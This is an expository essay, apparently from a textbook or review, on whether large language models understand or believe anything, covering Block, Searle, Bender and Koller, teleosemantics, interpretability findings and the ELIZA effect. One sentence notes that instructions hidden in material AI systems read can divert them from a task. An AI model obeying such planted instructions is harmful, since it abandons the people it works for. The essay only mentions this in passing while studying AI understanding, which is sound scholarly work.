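Block answers the objection that he has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning with the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops thinking of Jones as a genius, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows a performance to mislead us about what produced it. Block adds that his machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident instead of being written by people, because all the machine does is search a list.

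The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block does the calculation himself, starting from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could save space by storing a branching tree with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. The number of conversations would then depend only on the interrogator's fifty sentences, but it would still be (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰.

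Block thinks the machine's size is irrelevant. If intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity is intelligent, even something that could never exist in our universe, so one conceivable exception refutes the definition. Someone might say instead that the link between intelligence and sensible replies is a law of human psychology. Block replies that his machine would break physical laws about how much information fits into a given space, not psychological laws. His argument is a good answer to people who define intelligence by behaviour, but not to those who only treat conversation as evidence of it.

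Dennett responded to an early version of the argument in 1978 by suggesting redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. This excludes the table, but Block points out that it does so by setting a condition on inner processing, which is what he was arguing for. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a compact version of his machine might qualify, perhaps one with an 850-word vocabulary and some of ELIZA's tricks. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, since our methods may only postpone it.

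*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One difference from human behaviour is that the machine has nothing left to say after an hour, just as LOOK-UP had no entry for a fall of 2.5 seconds. Block answers that people stop too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. He agrees that people stop only because they die or run out of memory, and that their ability to use language has no built-in limit. But separating that ability from memory and lifespan takes a theory of inner mechanisms, which a purely behavioural definition cannot include.

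Block's requirement is weak, because his example of a machine that runs on a lookup table rules out only one kind of processing. He imagines Martians whose films we enjoy and who contribute to our journals, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He says that the lookup-table machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more. EQUATION is not a lookup table, and neither is an LLM, so his argument counts against an LLM's intelligence only if the LLM turns out to work in some similarly elementary way.

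### Content: the Chinese room

A program's processing, however rich, can leave open what it is about. Given the input 2, EQUATION returns 19.6, which we read as the number of metres an object falls in two seconds. But ½ × 9.8 × 2² is also the kinetic energy in joules of a 9.8-kilogram object moving at two metres per second. The program would run in exactly the same way on either reading, so nothing in its arithmetic favours the first.

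Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that no program could be enough to supply the missing content. He is arguing against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. Roger Schank and colleagues had written a program that answered questions about stories using stored information about restaurants. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't include that detail.

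Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing the program's work himself. He is locked in a room and given batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols by shape and handing back other symbols. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands.

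In the Chinese case, Searle has everything that a program could give a computer, and he understands nothing. He concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. His argument applies to many more systems than Block's, because a person could follow any formal rules, however sophisticated, without knowing what the symbols mean. In Searle's terms, programs have syntax but no semantics. Block, by contrast, thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols in this way would be intelligent, and he judges them by whether the causal relations among their inner states mirror those among ours.

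Critics who give the *systems reply* say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises everything and does all the work in his head. The man now contains the whole system and still doesn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that a subsystem inside him understands Chinese, Searle replies that it is nothing like the English one. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

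Searle concludes too quickly that because the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a car's wheels are round though the car is not. If we ask the man in English whether he understands the story, he will say no, but if we ask in Chinese, he will write yes, as a native speaker would. The English answer is a good report on the man, but the dispute is over whether it also applies to the system he has memorised. Searle fairly objects that the only reason critics have given for crediting the system with understanding is that it runs a program and gives good answers, and he worries that his stomach might count as understanding on the same grounds. The systems reply therefore needs to explain what gives the system's symbols meaning.

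The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he does not know this and understands no more than before. This is again a fact about the man. The robot's symbol for a hamburger now appears when a hamburger is in front of it, and the man cannot tell from his own understanding whether that gives the symbol a meaning.

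Searle holds that understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain. He allows that other materials might have the same powers, so Martians or an artefact could understand. He argues that simulating the brain's pattern of firing would not be enough, because water pipes and valves could reproduce that pattern without understanding anything. But he does not say which causal powers matter, so his account gives no way to check whether a particular machine has them.

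### Content: the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the question of content to systems that learn from text. They imagine two people exchanging messages through an undersea cable while an intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus never sees the world above the water, but it learns which messages tend to follow which and eventually joins in, imitating one of the speakers. They argue that it still does not know what words such as "rope" and "coconut" refer to. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the communicative intent behind it. The octopus has access only to forms, and so does a model that learns only by predicting text.

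Bender and Koller also expect the octopus to give itself away when a speaker asks it something complicated enough. Their claim about meaning does not depend on this prediction about behaviour. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the claim about meaning, by itself, implies nothing about how well a model trained only on text will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. The success of later LLMs therefore counts against the prediction but not against the claim about meaning. That claim also applies strictly only to models trained solely to predict text, while the makers of today's chatbots also train them on people's rankings, and often on images.

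The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of understanding, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes. If understanding a form includes connecting it with an intent, then a system that deals only with forms fails by definition. Other definitions give different results. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) appeals to Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense because they present it in different ways. If meaning includes sense as well as reference, an LLM's representations could carry some meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to the story itself, because an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication.

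Form also probably reveals something about the world, since how people use words depends partly on what the world is like. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites work that maps a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of images, accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves that systems trained on forms without their context learn impoverished representations of what speakers intend. These results are compatible, because a limit on how much of a speaker's intention one can recover from text does not show that one can recover none of it.

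### Content: meaning and intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a stronger claim in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that LLMs lack these intentions.

In their main example, a speaker called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will judge that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention decides what "bat" means here, even though everything else favours the other reading. They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words, arguing that any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many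 possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which conventions apply. The intention need not be explicit, as long as Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that LLMs lack even implicit intentions because an LLM encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the initial vector. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer of the network revises a token's vector based on the surrounding text, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in sentences about caves and cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors would still be open to many interpretations. But so are patterns of activity in neurons, which means this argument cannot by itself show that the vectors have no content.

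Critics of Hattiangadi and Schoubye mostly attack the idea that meaning always requires an intention. Suppose Lucy, who knows nothing else about Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim, she still refers to Peano and says something false about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen infer that a name can refer through its history of use in a community, and that an LLM trained on the community's texts may use the name in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is not talking about the emperor, so they conclude that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Millière and Buckner report two responses. One is that an LLM's design makes it continue existing patterns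 of use, which serves the same function as the intention does in people. The other is that mechanical repetition can pass on reference without any intention.

A photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing, and Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that LLM outputs derive their meaning from human texts in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond by imagining a community whose language looks exactly like English but has very different meanings. An LLM trained on its texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs, so meaning has no influence on what it produces. But a photocopier in that community would also make the same copies as ours, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The stronger objection is that LLMs write new sentences. They can even introduce names for parts of a picture they have just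 made out of text characters, and those names aren't copied from any original. Lederman and Mahowald deal with such cases by attributing intentions to LLMs after all.

Meaning might instead come from the inferences that connect words. On this view, "and" means what it does because we infer "A" from "A and B", and an LLM could learn that pattern from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical switch can have the same structure, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false". As with EQUATION, the difficulty is that a structure on its own fits more than one subject.

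### History: what a state is for

If several interpretations fit the same inner state, something has to determine which one is correct. The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever causes it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog whose brain enters a certain state when a fly goes past. Bees sometimes cause the same state. The proposal implies that the state is about flies or bees, so a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. No state could ever be wrong on this view, yet being able to be wrong is part of what makes something a representation.

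The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske answer this by appealing to function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive. Likewise, the frog's state has the function of indicating flies if it helped the frog's ancestors to catch them. When a bee triggers that state, the state fails to perform its function. Millikan emphasises natural selection, while Dretske emphasises learning, through which an inner state can come to control an animal's behaviour because of what it indicates. On both views, a complete description of a system as it is now would not settle what its states are about.

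Machines can meet this requirement, because training also selects inner states for what they do. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", an LLM has to track that "keys" is plural. Millière and Buckner suggest that training favours states that do this, which gives those states a function and makes it possible for them to be wrong. That function concerns only text, and next-token prediction does not look like the right training to produce states about the world. Mollo and Millière have argued that posttraining can produce them, because people then rank answers partly by whether they are true, and so select states that help the model get facts right. If they are correct, a system can have content about the world without a camera or arms, and adding these, as the robot reply to Searle proposes, would not guarantee such content.

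A history of selection may still be too coarse to fix content. If nearly every small dark thing that moved near the frog's ancestors was a fly, then a state that indicated flies and a state that indicated small dark moving things would have been equally useful, and history does not determine which of them the frog has. It also seems strange that the past should matter so much. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained LLM, the two models would answer every question alike, but on this view only the trained one's states would be about anything. The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, a chance duplicate of a human being, raises the same problem for people. Defenders can accept these results and point out that a state can be mistaken only if something sets the standard it fails to meet. Chen and colleagues raise the more practical case of small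 models, which developers sometimes train on a larger model's output. Such a model has a less direct connection to the world, and it is unclear whether it therefore understands less even if it performs as well.

### Experience

The most demanding view is that understanding is at least partly conscious. In his later work, Searle argued that a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. David Bourget (2017) distinguishes believing a proposition from grasping it. Someone who sees no colours at all can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without fully grasping it. Bourget thinks consciousness explains grasping better than the ability to draw the right inferences does. A colour-blind scientist could learn a great many inferences about red things and still seem to be missing something, which supports his view.

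Chen and colleagues give an example that does not depend on colour. A person can know that the Sun is about 1.3 million times the size of the Earth and calculate with the figure. Seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn gives a much deeper understanding, or perhaps a different kind. If that understanding involves consciously imagining the sizes, a system without conscious experience could not have it.

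Opponents can explain the example by what the picture lets people do. Someone who has seen the ball and the peppercorn will probably make a better guess at how many Earths would fit side by side across the Sun (about 109). Perhaps the understanding consists in that improvement, and experience is only how humans get it. Another problem for the view is that a person in dreamless sleep still understands English, so understanding a language cannot require having an experience at the time. Searle's version avoids this problem because it requires only that the state could become conscious. But then we need a reason why that possibility matters, given that so much of our understanding happens unconsciously. For example, readers usually know at once what "it" refers to in a sentence, with no experience of having worked out the answer.

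Chen and colleagues suggest that we deny that the man in Searle's Chinese room understands the story partly because he lacks the experiences a Chinese speaker has when reading it. People who find the example convincing could therefore be reacting to the absence of an experience, although Searle presents it as an argument about meaning.

### Four separate claims

A system can meet any one of these requirements and fail another. EQUATION does more than look up its answers, but its arithmetic does not make it about falling objects. Block's machine fails on processing but has a good history, since people who knew what they were talking about wrote every line on its tape. The LLM with random weights processes information exactly as its trained twin does but fails on history. Millikan would say it also fails on content, though someone who thinks meaning comes from inferential connections could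 disagree. If function fixes content, the frog's state is about flies whether or not frogs feel anything.

A sceptic who says that a machine "has no inner understanding" may be making any of at least four claims, and different things would count against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It produces its answers by too crude a method. | Finding a richer mechanism inside it |
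| Its inner states are not about anything. | A theory of content whose conditions those states meet |
| It has the wrong history. | Records showing that training selected its states for tracking the subject |
| It has no conscious experience. | Evidence of experience, which nobody has an accepted way of measuring |

Researchers who find a rich mechanism inside an LLM have answered sceptics whose objection is based on Block's machine, but not yet those whose objection is based on the Chinese room.

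## Positions between the two

Several philosophers think that behaviour is not enough and require an inner state or mechanism with a particular function, but they do not require conscious experience or a human way of thinking. Others hold that "understand" has several senses, some more demanding than others.

### Lean mental kinds

Many people say that chatbots know, believe and want things. Grzankowski and colleagues treat this as evidence about what those words mean, although other considerations can override it. They compare these words to "plant". Science can correct ordinary usage by showing that kelp is not a plant, but usage still helps determine which biological group the word refers to. The group of all green plants fits usage better than a narrower group that would exclude much of what people call plants. Similarly, if people readily apply "belief" to LLMs, theorists of belief should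 look for a kind of state that humans and LLMs could share. There may be no such kind, and people can be wrong about a particular system, as some were about ELIZA.

Usage may be weaker evidence here than it is for plants because, as Shevlin (2026) points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, developers deliberately design chatbots to seem human. In one survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious or sentient.

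Grzankowski and colleagues do not want to follow usage that far. They call consciousness, rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency metaphysically demanding because these tend to presuppose a richly integrated cognitive architecture. Belief and desire require much less on accounts such as Fodor's, where an inner state with the right content and causal role is enough. For example, a state with the content that a shop is closed might combine with a desire for bread to make someone go to another shop. Grzankowski and colleagues call such a state an *F-belief*.

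They claim that Fodor's account is plausible, not that it is correct, and that we may attribute beliefs to an LLM that satisfies it if we make clear that we mean belief in this sense. But then the attribution looks true by stipulation, since anyone can define a word so that a machine satisfies it. For example, we could say that a program "T-believes" whatever its table contains. LOOK-UP would then have T-beliefs about falling objects, but this wouldn't tell us whether it believes anything.

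They answer that Fodor's conditions are not arbitrary. Even if the conditions leave out parts of human belief, such as self-awareness or emotional texture, they may pick out a simpler kind of state that is real and genuinely mental. Their working hypothesis is that LLMs sometimes have such states.

This answer is only partly successful. F-belief differs from T-belief because it supports predictions. For example, an assistant with the F-belief that a shop is closed, and the goal of helping a customer, should stop recommending the shop, suggest another and explain why. But a sceptic can accept that F-belief is a useful category and still deny that it is a mental one. The definition also requires the state to have content, so someone persuaded by Bender and Koller could accept it and still say that no LLM trained only on text has F-beliefs, because nothing inside it is about shops.

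### Deep and shallow concepts

Shevlin has another reason for treating belief differently from, say, nausea. Some of our concepts of mental states are *deep*, meaning that whether they apply to a system depends on how it works inside. Others are *shallow* and depend relatively little on the inner workings.

Mental imagery is an example of a deep concept. By some estimates, about 4% of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no mental imagery. They can still do tasks for which most people use imagery, such as working out how a rotated object would look. They tend to be slower at this but more accurate. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, so having imagery must involve more than being able to do the tasks.

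Nausea is deep because it depends on particular bodily functions. Boredom may be shallower, since one could describe it as having less stimulation than one expects or prefers. According to Shevlin, belief and desire are shallow too. If a colleague keeps buying lottery tickets, we conclude from his behavior that he wants to win, without any theory about his brain.

One might object that this is only a question about words. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether a computer can think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this usage makes no difference to the physics of either. Shevlin largely agrees, but replies that people who ask whether their AI companion understands them are using the word in its ordinary sense, and a technical report on the companion's architecture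 may not answer their question.

Philosophers also disagree about how much belief requires. Fodor's full theory requires thoughts to have parts that a thinker can recombine, so anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. Shevlin therefore presents it as one of the more demanding theories. Yet Grzankowski and colleagues, who include Shevlin, use Fodor's short definition as their example of an undemanding theory. Whether an LLM has beliefs in Fodor's sense may depend on how much of his full theory is added to the short definition.

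### Minimal cognitive agents

Shevlin suggests that LLMs may be *minimal cognitive agents*, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. On one rival view, an LLM merely plays a role. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. On the role-play view, we can treat this announcement like a line in a play, which helps us follow the character but is not true of anyone.

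That works well for claims about bodies and feelings. But an actor playing an angry character really intends to seem angry, and this intention explains the performance. If an LLM has nothing corresponding to the actor, it is hard to explain how it keeps up a stable character while searching the web, taking in new information and cooperating with other agents. Training on human text cannot be the whole explanation, because models with only that training tend to drift between voices and personalities. Further training makes them more stable, and a sceptic could say it does so without giving them beliefs. Shevlin thinks the sceptic's view becomes harder to maintain as the models do more.

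The answer also depends on what one wants to explain. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of receptor cell. A theory of vertebrate vision would include the details of the vertebrate cell, while a theory of animal vision would leave them out. Similarly, people feel discomfort at evidence against their beliefs, and LLMs probably do not. A theory of human belief might include this discomfort, but a theory of belief in all intelligent systems might leave it out.

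Such a theory risks attributing beliefs too widely. Dennett was content to attribute them to a chess computer, which many people would find absurd. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's states are useful only for chess, while an LLM's states cover almost every subject that people write about and can combine to produce new ideas and guide actions.

Shevlin also proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a profile along several dimensions. These might include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much feeling comes with it. Human beliefs vary in these ways. A belief about where the car keys are is very different from a religious conviction. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they do not adjust their other beliefs to fit.

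Suppose a user tells an LLM that a meeting has moved to Thursday. For the rest of the conversation, the LLM may draft emails and plan travel accordingly, and it will accept a correction. When the conversation ends, the state behind this behavior may vanish, and presumably no feeling ever came with it. The state is therefore quite like a human belief in some respects and unlike one in others. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to call the state a belief, because Shevlin does not specify how much each dimension matters. Shevlin also sets aside whether an LLM's states have content in a strong sense, and accepts that anyone who requires such content will find the argument incomplete.

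### Mechanisms of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in the network itself. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels:

- *conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing, such as a description of the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it;
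- *state-of-the-world understanding* connects things to one another in facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of changes;
- *principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them, as EQUATION's formula does for falling objects.

This concept is inflationary because two systems could give the same answers yet differ in all three respects. But researchers can test for it using *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a trained network.

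The evidence for conceptual understanding includes a pattern of activity that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared in response to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. To check whether the pattern affected the model's answers, the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum. The model then answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

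The Othello experiment is evidence of state-of-the-world understanding. Othello players take turns to place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. Li and colleagues gave their model only lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board. They left out every game that began with a certain move, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games. They also trained small separate networks, called *probes*, to work out the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

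A successful probe does not show that the model itself uses the information. A complicated probe might even do most of the calculation itself, working out the board from some record of the moves. Two further results make this unlikely. Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes were almost perfectly accurate if they looked for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of "black" and "white". Both teams also altered the model's internal activity, for example by replacing the pattern for a black disc with the pattern for a white one. The model then made moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Towards the end of a game, however, the model may stop using the board, as it seems to switch to simpler rules of thumb.

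For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz rely on the experiments with modular addition, in which a network moved from memorised answers to a general method. Nanda and colleagues used the equivalent of a clock face with 113 numbers, on which 55 plus 71 is 13. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to place numbers on a circle:

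1. A full turn of 360° stands for 113, so 55 becomes an angle of 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°.
2. The network combines the angles with formulas from trigonometry, such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The total is 401.4°, which is the same position on the circle as 41.4°.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this position. The number 13 lies at exactly 41.4°, so it gets the top score of 1.
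4. On this circle, 14 is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998, which is too close. The network therefore repeats the calculation on circles where the numbers go round several times faster, and adds up the scores.

To see how this helps, suppose that there are two circles, one of them twenty times as fast as the other.

| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
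| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

Each wrong answer in the table scores almost as high as 13 on one circle and much lower on the other. The real network used five circles. Nobody programmed this method into it, although the researchers penalised large weights during training, which favours compact methods over long lists of memorised answers.

The Othello and addition networks were small, and each learned a single task. Studies from 2025 found comparable mechanisms in much larger models, alongside cruder ones. When a version of Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum at about 92 while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. Merullo and colleagues separated the parts of a model that matter for many inputs from those that matter only for particular ones. Removing the specialised parts suppressed word-for-word recitation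 and factual recall but largely preserved logical reasoning.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that an LLM is a "motley mix" of mechanisms. In one kind of logic problem, for example, researchers found a mechanism that follows the logical form correctly, but others that respond to the plausibility of the premises can override it. To show that an LLM understood a particular question, one therefore has to show that a good mechanism produced the answer, not just that the model contains one.

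### Structure and content

Even then, it remains open what the mechanism is about, and Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that interpretability alone cannot settle this. Suppose researchers study a network that identifies animals and find the image that most strongly activates one small part of it. They see a dog's snout in the image and call that part a snout detector. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers themselves recognised the snout in it. Something has to make the network's activity about snouts. It might be the activity's usual causes, for instance, but that claim comes from a theory of content, not from the measurement.

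Cappelen and Dever also deny that a missing mechanism shows that a system is not reasoning. They imagine a speaker whose brain stores the rules of grammar but who usually adapts remembered sentences, and only occasionally checks these shortcuts against the rules. Someone observing the brain during speech would find the shortcuts and miss the rules the speaker is following. This is a good reason not to conclude too much from a failed search, but it does not count against a mechanism that researchers have found.

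Beckmann and Queloz require a representation to do more than correlate with something: it must also cause the relevant behaviour and help explain why that behaviour succeeds. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses two related principles, according to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*. Under the information principle, a state represents what it reliably correlates with. Under the use principle, what a state represents depends on its role in the system, so a state that regularly leads a system to say "cat" or respond to cats represents cats. Probing provides evidence mainly of correlation, but the Othello researchers also intervened on the activity they had found, which gave them evidence of use.

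These results still allow more than one interpretation. The list of moves determines the position on the board, so any activity that tracks whether a disc is white also tracks a complicated fact about the list. A sceptic can say that the model's states are about lists of moves and that the model has no concept of a disc. Someone who thinks content depends on function would have to ask whether the states acquired the function of tracking the disc's colour or the fact about the list.

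A belief also requires more than a concept. Chalmers points out that finding the concept of war active in a system does not show whether the system believes a war is happening or is trying to start one. He would like a running log of a system's beliefs and goals, but according to The Decoder, he thinks no existing method can provide one. To establish that an LLM has an F-belief, researchers would need to find a state that represents a whole proposition and show that it works as a belief rather than, for example, a goal.

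### Several senses of "understand"

Perhaps we don't have to choose between human belief and F-belief if both are worth talking about. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, takes a pluralist view and calls understanding a *travelling concept*, one that stays recognisably the same but takes on somewhat different features in different practices. We say that a school pupil understands calculus if she can do certain problems, but we expect more of a mathematics student, and an engineer may need a different kind of understanding. We also say that a child understands something well for a four-year-old. Whether an LLM understands calculus therefore has no single answer until someone specifies the purpose and who the LLM is being compared with.

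Chen and colleagues' four ingredients offer another way to be specific about understanding. One can say, for instance, that a system has the abilities that go with understanding grief but not the experience. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could then both be right, as long as each says which kind of understanding they mean.

Stokhof thinks that nature limits which concepts we can use, and that a practice must have some point for us. He regards understanding as an ability connected to others, such as deciding, caring and responding to circumstances. His watch cannot respond to circumstances in this way, so it reminds him to stand up every hour even when he is ill and the reminder is inappropriate. He thinks that to take part in a conversation, a machine must be able to do things that are unpredictable but intelligible, such as introducing a related topic or a new perspective. A random number generator's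 output is unpredictable but not intelligible. In 2025, Stokhof doubted that AI systems had enough of this autonomy, because instructions hidden in the material they were reading could divert them from a task.

If LOOK-UP understands in one sense and EQUATION in another, the two scientists can still ask which sense matters for a given purpose, and the answer is not a matter of taste. This is a reply to the worry that pluralism ends their argument without teaching either of them anything new about the programs. LOOK-UP is the better choice for someone who needs accurate distances only for falls already in the table, but predicting a longer fall requires a program that uses a general relation. Pluralism is less helpful to the user of a companion app who wants to know whether anyone is listening, because that user probably has one sense in mind already and a list of the others will not answer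 the question.

### Attributing cognition across the board

Cappelen and Dever see no need for special, thinner senses of these words. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, though they leave consciousness out of the discussion. They begin with what they regard as a simple observation. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us the answer. They do not accept that this is loose talk or pretence. They then add a series of links between capacities, including these:

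- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about the topic.
- Anything that knows things also believes them.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions.
- Anything that has intentions has goals, and anything that can choose actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.

Following the links from the observation leads to a system with knowledge, beliefs, intentions, goals and reasoning.

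Cappelen and Dever treat conversation as evidence of understanding, not as its definition. They compare it to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. Jones could be innocent, but it is still reasonable to conclude that he is the murderer. They think Block's machine and the Chinese room likewise show only that good conversation could mislead us. A sceptic who wants to use these examples against LLMs has to identify something that we have and the imaginary systems lack, explain why it matters, and show that LLMs lack it too.

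The links make it difficult to attribute some of these capacities to a model while denying it others. Someone might grant that Claude answers questions about Spain but deny that it knows anything about Spain. Cappelen and Dever reply that we usually find out what people know from their answers, so treating Claude differently requires a reason. The links also pose a problem for Grzankowski and colleagues, who are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to LLMs but class rational deliberation as demanding. If having goals and giving answers to suit them involves reasoning, it is harder to attribute goals to LLMs without also attributing reasoning.

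But someone who is sure that LLMs have no intentions can follow the links backwards and conclude that they do not really answer questions. The argument therefore depends heavily on the initial observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them. They put our accuracy at well over 99%, since we hardly ever make mistakes about people or refrigerators, and ELIZA fooled people only briefly.

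This record may not carry over to LLMs. Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we detect something that normally accompanies a mind, such as being a person, rather than the mind itself, in which case we could easily be wrong about a machine. They reply that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This suggests we do not rely on a familiar body, but it does not show that we are accurate without one, because a fictional creature has whatever mind its author gives it. With LLMs, our evidence is mainly conversation, which developers train them to be good at.

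A pluralist can also object that the argument uses "answer" in two senses. ChatGPT obviously answers the question about France in the undemanding sense that it responds correctly. But the link from answers to intentions is plausible only in the sense that Hattangadi and Schoubye would insist on, in which answering requires an intention to say something, and it isn't obvious that ChatGPT answers in that sense. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we don't check other people's intentions before deciding that they have answered us. That is true, but nobody doubts that other people have those intentions.

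## What judging by behaviour gets wrong

### ELIZA

People who judge by behaviour have been giving machines too much credit since the 1960s, when Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA. In his 1966 paper on the program, he explained why he had made it imitate a psychiatrist. If someone mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", they assume the remark has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they credited the program with understanding it lacked.

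*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the *ELIZA effect* as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. People do something similar even when no language is involved. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched simple shapes moving and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. This tendency may have evolved because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does an animal little harm, while failing to recognise a predator can be fatal.

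Someone with a deflationary concept of understanding can reply that ELIZA never met that standard. A few questions about boats would have exposed the program, so the people it fooled had not asked enough. Cappelen and Dever add that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but lasts with LLMs. Freire and colleagues answer that a longer-lasting impression may only be a stronger ELIZA effect.

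Whether more behaviour is better evidence depends on the capacity being judged. A longer sensible conversation is better evidence that a system can hold one, but when the question is whether the system feels any concern for the user, an hour of sympathetic remarks may be little better evidence than a minute of them.

### Potemkin understanding

LLMs pass many exams, which ELIZA could not have done. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

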